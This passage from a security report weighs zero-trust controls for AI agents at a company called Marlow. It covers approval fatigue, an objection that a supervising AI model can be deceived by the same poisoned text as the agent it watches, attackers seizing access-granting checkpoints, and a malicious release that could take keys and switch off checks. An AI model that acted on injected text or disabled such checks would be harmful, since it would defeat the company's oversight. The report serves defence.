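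Someone who has clicked "allow" 50 times in a day will probably not read the next request carefully. Ox Security's test showed how a user could give a malicious server lasting permission after seeing one harmless example. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend classifying actions by their likely impact and how easily someone can undo them, which would let a company reserve approval for the few serious ones. Limiting approvals this way conflicts with strict taint tracking, which could require approval for nearly everything. Narrow permissions reduce the number of requests because an agent that can't send mail doesn't need approval to send it.

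Yang and colleagues raise a strong objection to using one AI model to supervise another. The supervisor must read the same poisoned text to judge the request, so the text may deceive it too. The objection also applies to their own proposal, in which the second model examines the tool call and the history of the prompt that led to it. They therefore call for fixed limits alongside the supervisor. For example, a limit on where the agent can send mail would hold even if both models were fooled.

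The checkpoints become valuable targets. Rose and colleagues warn that an attacker who takes over the component that grants access could approve their own requests, and that work across the company could stop if that component fails. Marlow would be safer keeping this decision point on a separate system from its AI gateway, with few administrators and its own logs. The gateway is a convenient place for all these checks because every request to a model passes through it, but it already holds the provider keys. If the checks ran there too, a malicious release like the ones LiteLLM's customers received could take the keys and switch off the checks together.

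The word "zero" is also an overstatement, because Marlow would still have to trust its operating system, the service that issues credentials and the people who write the rules. The standard describes shrinking the areas of implicit trust and allows for some remaining uncertainty. The method does require Marlow to decide whom it trusts and for what, and lets it withdraw that trust later.

### Whether AI needs its own trust model

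The security researcher Kevin Beaumont blames poor security practice, not AI, for such incidents. The security firm CloudSEK argues that AI systems are targets because they connect to everything else. These views can be reconciled, because Beaumont is explaining why attackers succeed and CloudSEK is explaining why they choose these systems. LiteLLM made a familiar mistake when it failed to revoke a key, and the key mattered so much because the company had connected its agents to every repository it owned.

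Official advice differs in a similar way. ASD's ACSC and its partners, including NSA, want organisations to handle AI security within their existing frameworks rather than as a separate discipline, because AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats. Three weeks later, NSA wrote that agents bring new risks that established defences "do not adequately address". Its examples were agents that call new tools while they work, agents that accept each other's output without checking it, and information that leaks from one task into another.

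Most of NSA's recommendations use familiar methods, such as sandboxes, proxies, logs and input checks. NSA says that companies can apply most of its recommendations with standard software practices. The same methods would have helped in most of the known intrusions, including Salesloft Drift, where the AI model played no part.

An agent's request may still combine the wishes of its user with those of anyone whose text it has read. The usual remedy for a confused deputy is to check the permissions of whoever made the request, but with an agent, the checkpoint may be unable to identify them reliably. Marlow can manage most of its AI system under its ordinary security rules, but it needs an additional rule that text from outside the company can inform what an agent does but can never by itself authorise a serious action.
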